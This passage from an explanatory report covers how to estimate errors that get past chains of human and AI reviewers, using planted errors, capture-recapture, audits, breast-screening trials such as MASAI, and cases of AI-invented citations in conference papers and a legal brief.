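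The simulation assumes that people are equally good at finding errors whether or not the AI has missed them. In a case with no other flags, the AI and the reviewer remove a detectable error 64% of the time, and an ordinary search removes another 10% (half of the 20% that the AI misses), for a total of 74%. If people found only a quarter of the errors the AI had missed, the total would be 69%. The difference is small because the ordinary search contributes little here, but it would be larger in states where the AI misses many errors.

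Nobody has measured the 80% rates for such a tool, and it is still unknown whether AI can find these errors reliably. The public data also leave out households that were not eligible for benefits, so most states start the simulation with an error rate below their official one. That makes the threshold easier to reach than in practice.

### A measurement of errors passing downstream

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how much early mistakes affected later steps in an AI pipeline. The pipeline prepares reviews of scientific papers that are then used to test AI reviewers. AI models split each review into separate opinions and classify them by topic. When an author disputes an opinion, a model decides who was right, using the summary that a senior reviewer wrote about the paper. Doctoral students then checked the results for 50 papers.

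The later decision about who was right was mistaken 31.4% of the time when the classification was correct and 47.5% of the time when it was flawed. (These rates give longer reviews more weight.) Early mistakes therefore made later ones more likely, but only 11% of the material had a flawed classification, and it accounted for just 15.7% of the later errors. Perfect classification would have lowered the decisions' overall error rate from about 33% to 31% at most, if the error rate for correctly classified material stayed the same.

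This is much weaker than the doubling in the earlier example. If each uncorrected error stayed in the work and caused an average of 0.16 more errors in the next step, g would be 1.16. Three steps with 10 new errors each would then leave 7.0 errors after a single final review, or 2.6 with a review after every step. The early reviews would prevent about 4 errors, compared with 11 in the earlier example.

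Even the 16-point difference may exaggerate how far errors spread, because a confusing discussion can cause mistakes in both steps. All the decisions were correct for 48% of papers and all were wrong for 18%, and Deng and colleagues conclude that some papers are harder than others. The students' judgements were also uncertain, particularly for rejected papers, where the students tended to side with the reviewer against the author. In a second part of the pipeline, only two entries had earlier mistakes, too few to measure the effect of those mistakes.

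When errors cluster in difficult cases, the calculation at the start of this section underestimates the share of clean runs. Suppose one run in ten is difficult, with a 50% chance of error at each of the ten steps, and the other nine are free of errors. The average chance of error per step is still 5%, but 90% of runs are clean without any review, compared with 59.9% when errors are spread evenly. The total number of errors is the same on average, but they all fall in the difficult runs, which contain about five each. If an organisation can recognise those runs in advance, it can concentrate its reviewers on them.

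## Estimating how many errors got through

A review log records the errors that reviewers caught, but not the ones they missed. If a log lists 60 confirmed errors, the work may have contained 65 errors or 600, so the catch rate would be about 92% or 10%. To narrow that range, an organisation needs evidence from outside the log. It can plant known errors, compare the errors that reviewers find when they read the same work separately, or re-examine a sample of the work that passed.

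### Planted errors

If someone plants 40 errors in a set of documents and a reviewer finds 24 of them, the reviewer's estimated catch rate is 60%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many planted errors.

The same test can estimate the number of real errors. Suppose the reviewer also found 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are 60% of the real errors, so there were 50 in total and 20 remain. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace this method to Mills, who used it in software testing. They also report an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the real errors, there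 were 75 in total and 45 remain, not 20.

The result of a planted-error test therefore depends on the kinds of errors planted. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had twelve AI systems review them. The errors were split roughly equally among four types: citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, give or take about 7 percentage points. Its catch rate there was only 18% for citation errors, compared with 73% to 80% for the other types. If 70% of the errors had concerned citations and 10% had been of each other type, it would have caught only about 36% overall.

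The difficulty of a planted error is also hard to judge in advance. Zubeldia and colleagues labelled each error subtle, clear or blatant. Among general issues, the AI reviewers caught more of the subtle errors than of the clear ones, because the subtle errors included typos and repeated words, while the clear ones included contradictions between the methods and the results.

Someone also has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted error, and in this study a panel of three AI models did. One of the researchers judged 132 of the same cases without seeing the panel's decisions and disagreed with five. In all five, the panel had credited the reviewer with catching an error that the researcher thought the reviewer had missed. On that paper, the catch rate was 35% by the panel's decisions and 31% by the researcher's.

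Because experimenters know about every planted error, they can also count how many two reviewers both miss. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, missed 29% of the astrophysics errors, and the coding assistant Claude Code, with similar instructions, missed 39%. Under the multiplication rule, both would miss 11.5%. The correlation of 0.27 between their results implies about 17.5%, so Claude Code missed roughly 60% of the errors that Skepthical missed. Almost half of the gap between 11.5% and 17.5% arises because the systems tended to struggle with the same types of error, especially citation errors.

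### A planted-defect result that its author withdrew

Testing a reviewer many times on the same few errors makes the results look more certain than they are. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared several versions of an AI code reviewer on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each version three times on each piece. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while one that reviewed it once found it in 14. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only 1.7% of the time, but each version's 24 runs reused the same eight pieces of code.

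But the three runs on the same code usually gave the same result, so they added little information. When Kwon treated each piece of code as a single observation, the figure rose from 1.7% to 6.25% in one comparison and from 1.9% to 10.9% in another. Kwon therefore no longer claims that any of the versions differ. Detecting a difference reliably would take between 12 and 25 pieces of code, depending on the size of the difference, and more runs on the same eight would not help.

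Kwon also withdrew the explanation that the apparent improvement came from showing each AI model another model's findings before its second review. The models found the defect in 18 runs when they saw those findings and in 22 when they did not. Before the second review, the counts were already 15 and 20, although the instructions up to that point were identical. That gap of five is larger than the gain from either second review, which was three with the findings shown and two without.

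### Overlap between reviewers

An organisation can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any if two reviewers read the same work separately. Suppose Reviewer A finds 30 errors, Reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. B found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B catches 60% of all errors too, then B's 24 errors are 60% of the total, which is 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

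Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. They use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks, which is why the general method is known as capture-recapture. Together, A and B found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 remain. We can also calculate the remainder directly from the errors that only one reviewer found:

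estimated errors missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both = 12 × 6 ÷ 18 = 4

The method assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. The multiplication rule makes the same assumption, so you can't use an overlap estimate to check the rule. From the same counts, A's catch rate is 75% and B's is 60%, and the rule gives 40 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 4 escapes.

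The estimate can be far too low when some errors are harder to find than others. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, two reviewers each find 60, of which about 48 are the same. The estimated total is 60 × 60 ÷ 48.25, or about 75, but there are 100. The reviewers have found about 72 different errors between them, so the method estimates that 3 escaped, when 28 did. Both reviewers find nearly all the easy errors, so their findings overlap heavily, which would mean they had found nearly everything if all errors were equally hard to find.

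Reviewers with opposite strengths instead make the method overestimate how many errors escaped. In the earlier example of such a pair, each reviewer finds 60 errors but only about 24 are found by both, so the method estimates about 55 escapes when there are fewer than 4.

Overlap estimates also require A and B to review the same items without seeing each other's comments. In a chain where flagged items leave the batch, B never sees the errors A caught, so there is no overlap to count. If B reads A's comments first, B will probably confirm many of them, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The counts must also exclude false alarms.

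It can also be hard to tell whether two comments describe the same error. If three of the 18 shared errors in the first example go unmatched, the reviewers appear to share only 15, and the estimated number of missed errors rises from 4 to 9. Kwon faced this problem when tracing whether an AI reviewer kept its first findings after a second review. The reviewer had rewritten many of the titles, so in one version a strict comparison of the wording matched 91% of the findings and a looser comparison matched 97%.

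### Trials in software inspection

In 1992, software researchers began using capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remained after inspections, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The researchers in an early study had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they could not know which defects they had all missed.

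Briand and colleagues tested the method against known totals. Software professionals at NASA had separately inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions. The defects had arisen naturally as people wrote the documents, and two of the documents contained 27 and 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no variant of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low.

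For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimate, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds to the number of different errors found a share of those that only one reviewer found:

estimated total = errors found + (k − 1)/k × errors found by only one of the k reviewers

In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, two reviewers find about 72, including 23.5 that only one of them found. The jackknife estimate is 83.5, which is better than 75 but still too low. Four reviewers find about 84, including 21 that only one of them found, and the estimate is 100. It matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, but adding reviewers does improve the estimate, because together they find more of the hard errors.

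Estimates of this kind can't count errors that no reviewer is able to find. In the earlier example, where 25 of the 100 errors are uncatchable, four reviewers together find nearly all of the other 75. Hardly any of those are found by only one reviewer, so the jackknife estimate is about 76.

Grouping errors by difficulty can also improve the estimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) reports that it did so for a document with spelling and grammar mistakes. In our example, separate calculations for the easy and hard errors would give exactly 50 of each. But the groups have to match real differences in difficulty, which are harder to see in a list of findings than in an invented example.

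The estimates can also be too high. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied requirements documents from a university course. Estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. They still considered the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. That decision needs less accuracy than estimating how many errors a customer will receive.

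Current advice on AI tools doesn't always mention these problems. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide for people who work with AI, calculates that two independent tools with catch rates of 55% would together catch about 80% of errors. It also suggests that two to three structured reviews find nearly all defects, based partly on a case study in which each review produced fewer new findings. New findings also fall in the example with easy and hard errors, where three reviews find 60, 12 and 7 errors, but 21 remain.

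### What agreement and overlap can establish

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider systems in which AI models screen a large collection and a person judges only the items the models select. They work out what different kinds of evidence could show about the AI reviewers, even with unlimited data.

They prove that agreement between models does not establish that the models are right. Suppose several AI models check reports by reading the same summary of the source documents, and the summary hides an error in 10% of the reports. The models can't tell these reports from the others, so any verdict based on the summary is wrong for at least 10% of the reports, however many models vote. The models would vote the same way if 90% of the reports contained a hidden error.

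Overlap is more informative. If the reviewers' misses are positively dependent, the Lincoln-Petersen figure becomes a minimum. Under positive dependence, errors that both reviewers found and errors that both missed are at least as common as they would be by chance, so

found by both × missed by both ≥ found only by A × found only by B

Dividing by the number found by both gives the earlier formula for missed errors, but with "at least" in place of "equals". In the example with easy and hard errors, we can conclude only that at least 3 errors escaped, which is true but not very useful, because 28 did.

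The minimum can be far more useful when reviewers rarely find the same things. Chang and Zhang give an invented example in which three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers for a conference. Together they nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. Of the 120, each reviewer nominated 30 that neither of the others did, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12.

The minimum comes from the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate. The first reviewer alone nominated 30 of these, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The number of acceptable papers that all three missed is therefore at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150, so the reviewers found at most 44% (120 of 270).

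Leaving out the third reviewer's nominations lowers the estimate of missed papers. The first two reviewers nominated 54 acceptable papers each, with 18 in common, which gives an estimated total of 162. Since the three reviewers together found 120, that would suggest only 42 missed papers. The estimate is lower partly because of the 12 papers that everyone nominated, which were probably the easiest to recognise.

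| Evidence | Acceptable papers missed | Share of acceptable papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' decisions on the 200 nominated papers | 0 to 800 | 13% to 100% |
| The same, with a record of who nominated each paper, assuming positive dependence | 150 to 800 | 13% to 44% |
| An audit of 192 of the other 800 papers, if 36 are acceptable | 100 to 200 | 38% to 55% |

Only the audit gives a useful upper limit on the number of missed papers, and it needs no assumption about how the reviewers depend on each other. Finding 36 acceptable papers in a sample of 192 suggests about 150 among all 800, and a sample of this size gives an estimate accurate to within 50 papers with 95% confidence. The required sample size does not grow with the number of AI reviewers. The audit can also test the assumption of positive dependence. If it found only 12 acceptable papers, the estimate would be 50 and the upper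 limit 100, which contradicts the minimum of 150 implied by that assumption.

The conference could instead add a fourth AI reviewer. Each existing reviewer found 30 acceptable papers that the other two missed. If the new reviewer is interchangeable with them, it should add no more than 30 on average, because finding papers that three others missed is harder than finding papers that two missed. That would leave at least 120 of the 150 undiscovered. But a fourth reviewer might cost much less than the audit, which uses almost all of the 200 extra expert reviews that the conference can afford.

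The same arithmetic applies to error review. If the items were drafts and the three AI reviewers had flagged 200 of them, 120 of which contained errors, at least 150 other faulty drafts would have passed.

### Audit samples

The easiest audit to interpret is one that finds no errors. If a share p of passed items contain an error, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A sample of 300 clean items therefore supports a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3/n:

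| Items audited, all clean | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To confirm the bound of 0.4% for the medical directories, Yi would have needed about 750 clean fields instead of 60.

When an audit does find errors, an organisation can combine the result with the review log to estimate a catch rate. In the batch of 1,000 drafts from the opening section, reviewers caught 88 errors and released 734 items. If an audit of 300 of those items finds 5 errors, the estimated number of released errors is 5/300 × 734, or about 12, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 24. The chain's catch rate is then about 88%, and probably between 79% and 94%.

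Released work can have a low error rate even when the catch rate is low. If the 300 items had been clean, there would probably be at most 7 errors among the 734. With 88 errors caught, the catch rate would be at least 93%. But if the drafts had been so good that reviewers caught only 5 errors, the catch rate could be as low as 42%, because up to 7 could still have escaped.

These calculations treat the sampled items as independent. If 300 paragraphs come from ten reports, and errors cluster in a few reports, the sample provides much less information about the rest. Kwon found no false claims among 178 from one version of the AI code reviewer, which would support an error rate below about 2%. Kwon declines to use that limit, partly because the claims came from repeated reviews of the same eight pieces of code.

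### Errors by the auditor

An auditor can miss errors too. If the auditor catches 70% of the errors in the sample, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 apparently clean items rises from 1% to 1.4%, and the estimate from the earlier audit, which found 5 errors, rises from 12 escapes to about 17.

Correcting the results with the auditor's ordinary catch rate can underestimate how many errors got through, because the audited items contain only errors that earlier reviewers missed. Suppose the auditor has the same strengths as the reviewers in the example with easy and hard errors. The auditor catches 60% of errors in a full set, but only about 7 of the 28 that got past the first two reviewers. Dividing 7 by 60% gives about 12 escapes, less than half the true number. An auditor needs more time or better sources than the reviewers had, or a different method, because a third reading of the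 same kind will mostly miss the same errors.

False alarms inflate an audit's error estimate. If an auditor wrongly flags 2% of sound items, a sample of 300 with 5 real errors will also produce about 6 false ones, so someone needs to confirm each finding. A second opinion from an AI model may not be enough. Kwon had another model re-examine 40 of the scoring program's verdicts, and it agreed with all of them. Kwon points out that the two models could share mistakes, and that 40 agreements out of 40 are still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

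Because errors are rare in passed work, it also helps to plant some in the audit sample, ideally ones like those that got past the reviewers in earlier audits.

### Auditing some items more often than others

An organisation can find more errors with the same effort if it concentrates on doubtful items, but it still has to sample the others to estimate how many errors it missed. Suppose an AI system is unsure about 200 of 1,000 decisions. An auditor checks all 200 and finds 30 errors, then checks a random 80 of the other 800 and finds 2. Each of those 800 decisions had a 1 in 10 chance of being checked, so each error found among them represents about 10, and the 2 errors represent about 20. The estimated total is therefore 30 + 20 = 50 errors. The auditor found 32, which leaves about 18 among the unchecked decisions.

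*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to decide which AI decisions a person should check, aiming to leave no more than a chosen share α of the AI's errors unaudited. Each decision comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold and checks each decision above it with a small probability γ.

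The threshold moves whenever the auditor finds an error. With a step size of η, it changes as follows:

- After an error in a spot check, it rises by η × (1 − γ − α)/γ, so the auditor checks more decisions.
- After an error below the threshold, it falls by η × α, so the auditor checks fewer.

With α at 10% and γ at 5%, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold. The adjustment has to be large because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors, 19 of which went out unaudited.

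Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unaudited errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of AI errors. This holds regardless of the quality of the confidence scores, so poor scores lead to more auditing but not to a higher share of unaudited errors. Without useful scores, leaving 10% of errors unaudited requires auditing about 90% of all decisions.

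The guarantee becomes precise only after many errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 5%, the possible difference is 120 divided by the number of errors. It falls to 10 percentage points after 1,200 errors and to 1 percentage point after 12,000. For work with few errors, the researchers offer a version that limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions.

They tested the method on tasks such as detecting unsafe chatbot responses, where the AI was often wrong or the content was often harmful. In one collection of 7,040 responses, 30% were unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses that escaped an audit stayed close to the target. In a smaller collection, that share slightly exceeded the target with two of the three methods they tried.

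The guarantee also assumes that the auditor is always right. If 10% of errors go unaudited and the auditor misses 30% of the rest, 37% of all errors escape (10% + 0.3 × 90%). An organisation that reported only the 10% would leave out the 27% of errors that the auditor checked but missed.

### Measuring a conditional miss rate

An organisation can also use an audit to measure the conditional miss rate of Reviewer B, who reads what Reviewer A has passed:

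1. Let B review the items that A has passed, under normal working conditions and without knowing which ones an auditor will check.
2. Have an auditor confirm which of B's flags are real errors.
3. Draw a random sample of the items that B passed, and have the auditor examine them thoroughly without access to A's or B's notes.
4. Divide the number of errors in the sample by the share of passed items that were in it. This estimates how many errors B missed.
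5. Divide that estimate by the sum of B's estimated misses and B's confirmed catches.

In the batch of 1,000 drafts, B caught 8 of the 20 errors that reached this stage and passed 734 items. If the auditor examines half of the passed items and finds 6 errors, B missed about 12, and the conditional miss rate is 12/(12 + 8), or 60%. One batch contains too few errors for a reliable estimate. Over ten such batches, B would catch 80 errors and pass 7,340 items. An audit of 2,000 of those items would find about 33 errors, which puts the conditional miss rate between roughly 52% and 66%.

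The estimate of B's miss rate will be too low if the auditor overlooks some of the errors B missed, because all of B's catches are still counted. If B's true miss rate is 60%, an auditor who finds only 70% of those misses would estimate it at about 51%.

To check whether the multiplication rule would have worked, the organisation also needs B's ordinary miss rate on the same kind of work. It can measure this by mixing a random selection of unscreened drafts in with the others B reviews, then auditing them in the same way. In this example the ordinary rate is 30%, half the conditional rate.

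To find out whether A's verdict influenced B, the organisation can send B a random sample of the items A passed, as if unscreened. If B misses 60% of the errors in those items too, hiding A's verdict won't help, and B probably needs different information or a different method of checking.

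## Measured results from AI-assisted review chains

Testing the multiplication rule on a real chain requires knowing which errors each reviewer missed and which ones all of them missed. Breast screening programmes come closest to having this information, because doctors diagnose many of the missed cancers within a couple of years. Most other chains have much less complete records.

### Two radiologists and a conference

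In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which covers the German programme, a consensus conference or an arbitrator may also need to settle a case. A conference can reduce false alarms by dismissing a suspicion that only one radiologist had, but it can also dismiss a real cancer that a radiologist flagged.

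The closest measure of escapes is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last round.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which the programme detected about 70% of cancers. If the two radiologists' misses were unrelated and the conference dismissed no real cancers, each radiologist would have to miss about 55% of cancers when reading alone, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. More likely, many of the missed cancers were hard for anyone to see. Some had probably not grown large enough to be visible, like the uncatchable errors in earlier examples.

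### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of the second radiologist's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, the software read each examination first and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, so they did not judge the images independently of it.

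About 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist, so radiologists made about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports a measured reduction of 44.2% and the number of cancers found. The other results come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

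| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The catch rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

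Escapes did not clearly fall. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a descriptive finding.

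Most of the improvement in the catch rate came from finding more cancers at screening. Finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women would have raised the rate to 78.4% even if interval cancers had not changed. But finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women lowered interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the known totals were 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the double-reading group. Chance could explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers in the double-reading group that were still undiagnosed at the end of the follow-up. If that group also had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, its catch rate was about 63%, not 73.8%. Many of the undiagnosed cancers probably grow slowly. A later screening might find them in time, and some might never cause harm, so finding those early would not help the patient.

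MASAI can't test the multiplication rule in the AI group. Most examinations there had one human reader, who could see the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate what the radiologist would have missed alone from what the AI missed. This hardly matters to someone choosing between the two arrangements, because if radiologists read low-scoring images faster or deferred to the AI, the number of interval cancers already includes the effect. Multiplying separately measured miss rates would leave it out.

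### Cancers that both radiologists and AI miss

The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives better evidence of overlap. It applied two versions of an AI model to past examinations. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the AI's misses were unrelated to the radiologists', the two percentages would be about the same.

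The newer version of the AI gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The upgrade made no difference for the cancers that radiologists miss, but a hospital that tested both versions only on known cancers would conclude that it had halved the AI's misses.

Some interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. But the AI gave its highest score to nearly half of all the interval cancers, so a second look at those images might have caught some.

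*AI software as a third reader* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with an AI risk score above a set threshold went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. Because all three readings covered the same women, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers.

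For every 100 cancers that the two radiologists found, the AI alone found 98, and one radiologist with the AI found 104. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore found only about 6% more cancers.

These figures compare cancers found, so turning them into catch rates requires an estimate from elsewhere of how many cancers were missed. If the two radiologists caught 73.8% of all cancers, as in MASAI, the AI alone caught 72.3% and the AI with one radiologist caught 76.8%. In that case, the AI missed 27.7% of cancers, and the radiologist caught about 16% of those, or 4.4% of all cancers.

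Two radiologists who together catch 73.8% of cancers must each catch at least 37% on average. If their misses were unrelated to the AI's, one radiologist would therefore catch at least 37% of the cancers that the AI missed, more than twice the 16% above. But the ratios have margins of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and the difference would disappear if one ratio were at the top of its range and the other at the bottom.

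### AI within double reading

The German study PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women, examined a different arrangement, in which screening kept its two radiologists and consensus conference and added AI as support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling more women. Subtracting the cancers leaves about 31 false alarms per 1,000 with AI and 33 without.

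Denmark's AI-assisted programme was closer to MASAI. One radiologist read the examinations the AI scored as probably normal, and two read the rest. The cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' workload fell by 33.5%.

Neither study assigned women to AI at random, so differences between the women, the radiologists or the equipment may explain part of the results. The figures also count only the cancers that screening found. MASAI shows that this count can rise a lot while interval cancers change little, so the figures don't measure how many fewer cancers screening missed.

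### Planted errors in radiology reports

Planted errors allow a direct test of the multiplication rule, and Shen, Wu and colleagues came close to one in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. They gave 100 Chinese emergency reports to the AI model DeepSeek-R1 and to two groups of six radiologists. Half of the reports contained errors, 64 in total, such as a missing finding or "right" in place of "left". All the readers worked separately.

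The AI model caught 39 of the 64 errors at first and 54 after receiving six example reports. Among the radiologists compared with the AI after it received the examples, catch rates ranged from 52% for a resident (a doctor in training) to 94% for a senior radiologist. The published comparison covers each reader alone, not the AI paired with a radiologist, but it gives each reader's misses by type of error, which is enough to calculate the most errors that the AI and a given radiologist could both have missed.

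| Radiologist | Errors the radiologist missed | Missed by both, if independent | Most that both could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best senior radiologist | 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Better of the two mid-level radiologists | 19 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Weaker of the two residents | 31 | 4.8 | 10 |

The AI missed 10 errors, so the resident could have missed all 10 and caught nothing the AI didn't. The senior radiologist must have caught at least 8 of the 10.

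Shen and colleagues also report agreement between readers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between the AI with examples and the radiologists ranged from 0.09 to 0.45. If those values describe agreement on the 64 errors, the AI and the mid-level radiologist both missed between 4 and 8 errors, compared with the 3 expected if their misses were independent. If the values cover all 100 reports, we can't tell from them how many errors both missed, because readers also agree when both pass a sound report.

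When two readers are good at catching different types of error, the multiplication rule can slightly overestimate how many errors both will miss. Without the example reports, the AI caught 17 of 18 confusions of left and right but only 3 of 12 omissions. One resident caught 5 of the 18 and 5 of the 12. Multiplying their overall miss rates predicts that both would miss 16.0 of the 64 errors. Multiplying separately for each type of error predicts 14.8, because the AI caught most of the left-right confusions that the resident missed.

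After receiving the examples, the AI caught all 12 omissions. The best partner for an AI reviewer may therefore change when someone rewrites its instructions, although 12 omissions are too few to measure the AI's catch rate precisely.

The same study included a test on 100 reports from two other hospitals, half of which had failed quality control. The AI caught 95% of the 60 errors, while a mid-level radiologist caught 72%. This is good evidence that the AI can work on reports from elsewhere. The test can't show how well the AI would catch errors that people overlook, because the hospitals' own checks had already caught the problems in the faulty reports.

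Shen and colleagues then gave the AI 800 real reports that had not yet received a senior review. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them. The other 90 were false alarms, about 11 per 100 reports, compared with 5 per 100 in the planted-error test. Around a fifth of the false alarms led to useful suggestions. To calculate a catch rate, we would also need the number of errors in the 593 reports that the AI passed.

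### Invented references in conference papers

In a widely reported case of invented references, by contrast, we know about the ones that got through review but not the ones reviewers caught. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025. At least three reviewers evaluated each paper.

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, published by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in January 2026, lists 100 references invented by AI that turned up in a scan of 4,841 of the accepted papers. It gives the number of papers affected as 51 in one place and 53 in another. The company GPTZero sells the software used for the search, so it benefits from showing that reviewers need help.

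The software flagged references it could not find online, and a person at the company then checked each one. Shmatko and colleagues counted a reference if it had faults typical of AI, such as made-up authors or a title blended from several real ones. They excluded spelling mistakes and dead links. This definition requires judging how the fault arose. One team whose paper was listed later supplied the correct reference and explained that they had made a mistake in generating it.

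The NeurIPS board confirmed in a statement that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations, or material invented by AI (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). But it said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given an AI model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

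The number of escapes depends on what counts as an error. Shmatko and colleagues point out that the conference's policy treats invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper. By that standard, every affected paper is an escape. There may be far fewer escapes if only references that undermine a paper's argument count.

Even an undisputed count of escapes would not give the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose 51 papers with invented references got through. The catch rate depends on how many other papers reviewers stopped or had corrected because of such references, which neither GPTZero nor the board reports:

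| Papers in which reviewers caught invented references | Papers that escaped | Joint catch rate | Catch rate of each of three reviewers, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0% | 0% |
| 51 | 51 | 50% | 21% |
| 459 | 51 | 90% | 54% |

Scanning the rejected papers would not show how many invented references reviewers caught, because reviewers may have rejected those papers for other reasons. To measure that, the conference would have to scan all papers before review, hide the results from reviewers, and count how many of the invented references they reported. Another conference, ICLR, has hired GPTZero to check future submissions during peer review. ICLR could measure its reviewers' catch rate if it withheld the results until they had submitted their reports.

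Some of the invented references were easy to recognise. Two listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", and others named John Doe and Jane Smith. One paper had at least 13 invented references, several with placeholder letters in an identification number. A reviewer who read those reference lists carefully would probably have noticed. Either no reviewer noticed, or one did and the conference accepted the paper anyway. Three reviewers who concentrate on methods and results may be good at finding scientific errors, but if none of them looks at the references, their joint miss rate for invented references is 100%.

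### A legal brief that passed through two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a California insurance case, sworn statements describe what each person in the review chain did. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle a dispute over which documents the insurer could withhold. In April 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. He found that about nine were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited decisions did not exist, and several quotations were false.

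Lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, had worked on the brief. Their statements describe the following steps:

| Step | What the person did | What the person assumed about the outline's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, by a lawyer at Ellis George | Produced it with AI tools | The people drafting the brief would check them |
| Draft, by an associate at K&L Gates | Used the outline and checked only the cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked them |
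| Comments, by a partner at K&L Gates | Reviewed the argument in general terms | Someone would check them before filing |
| Final version, by Ellis George | Approved the revisions and filed the brief | |

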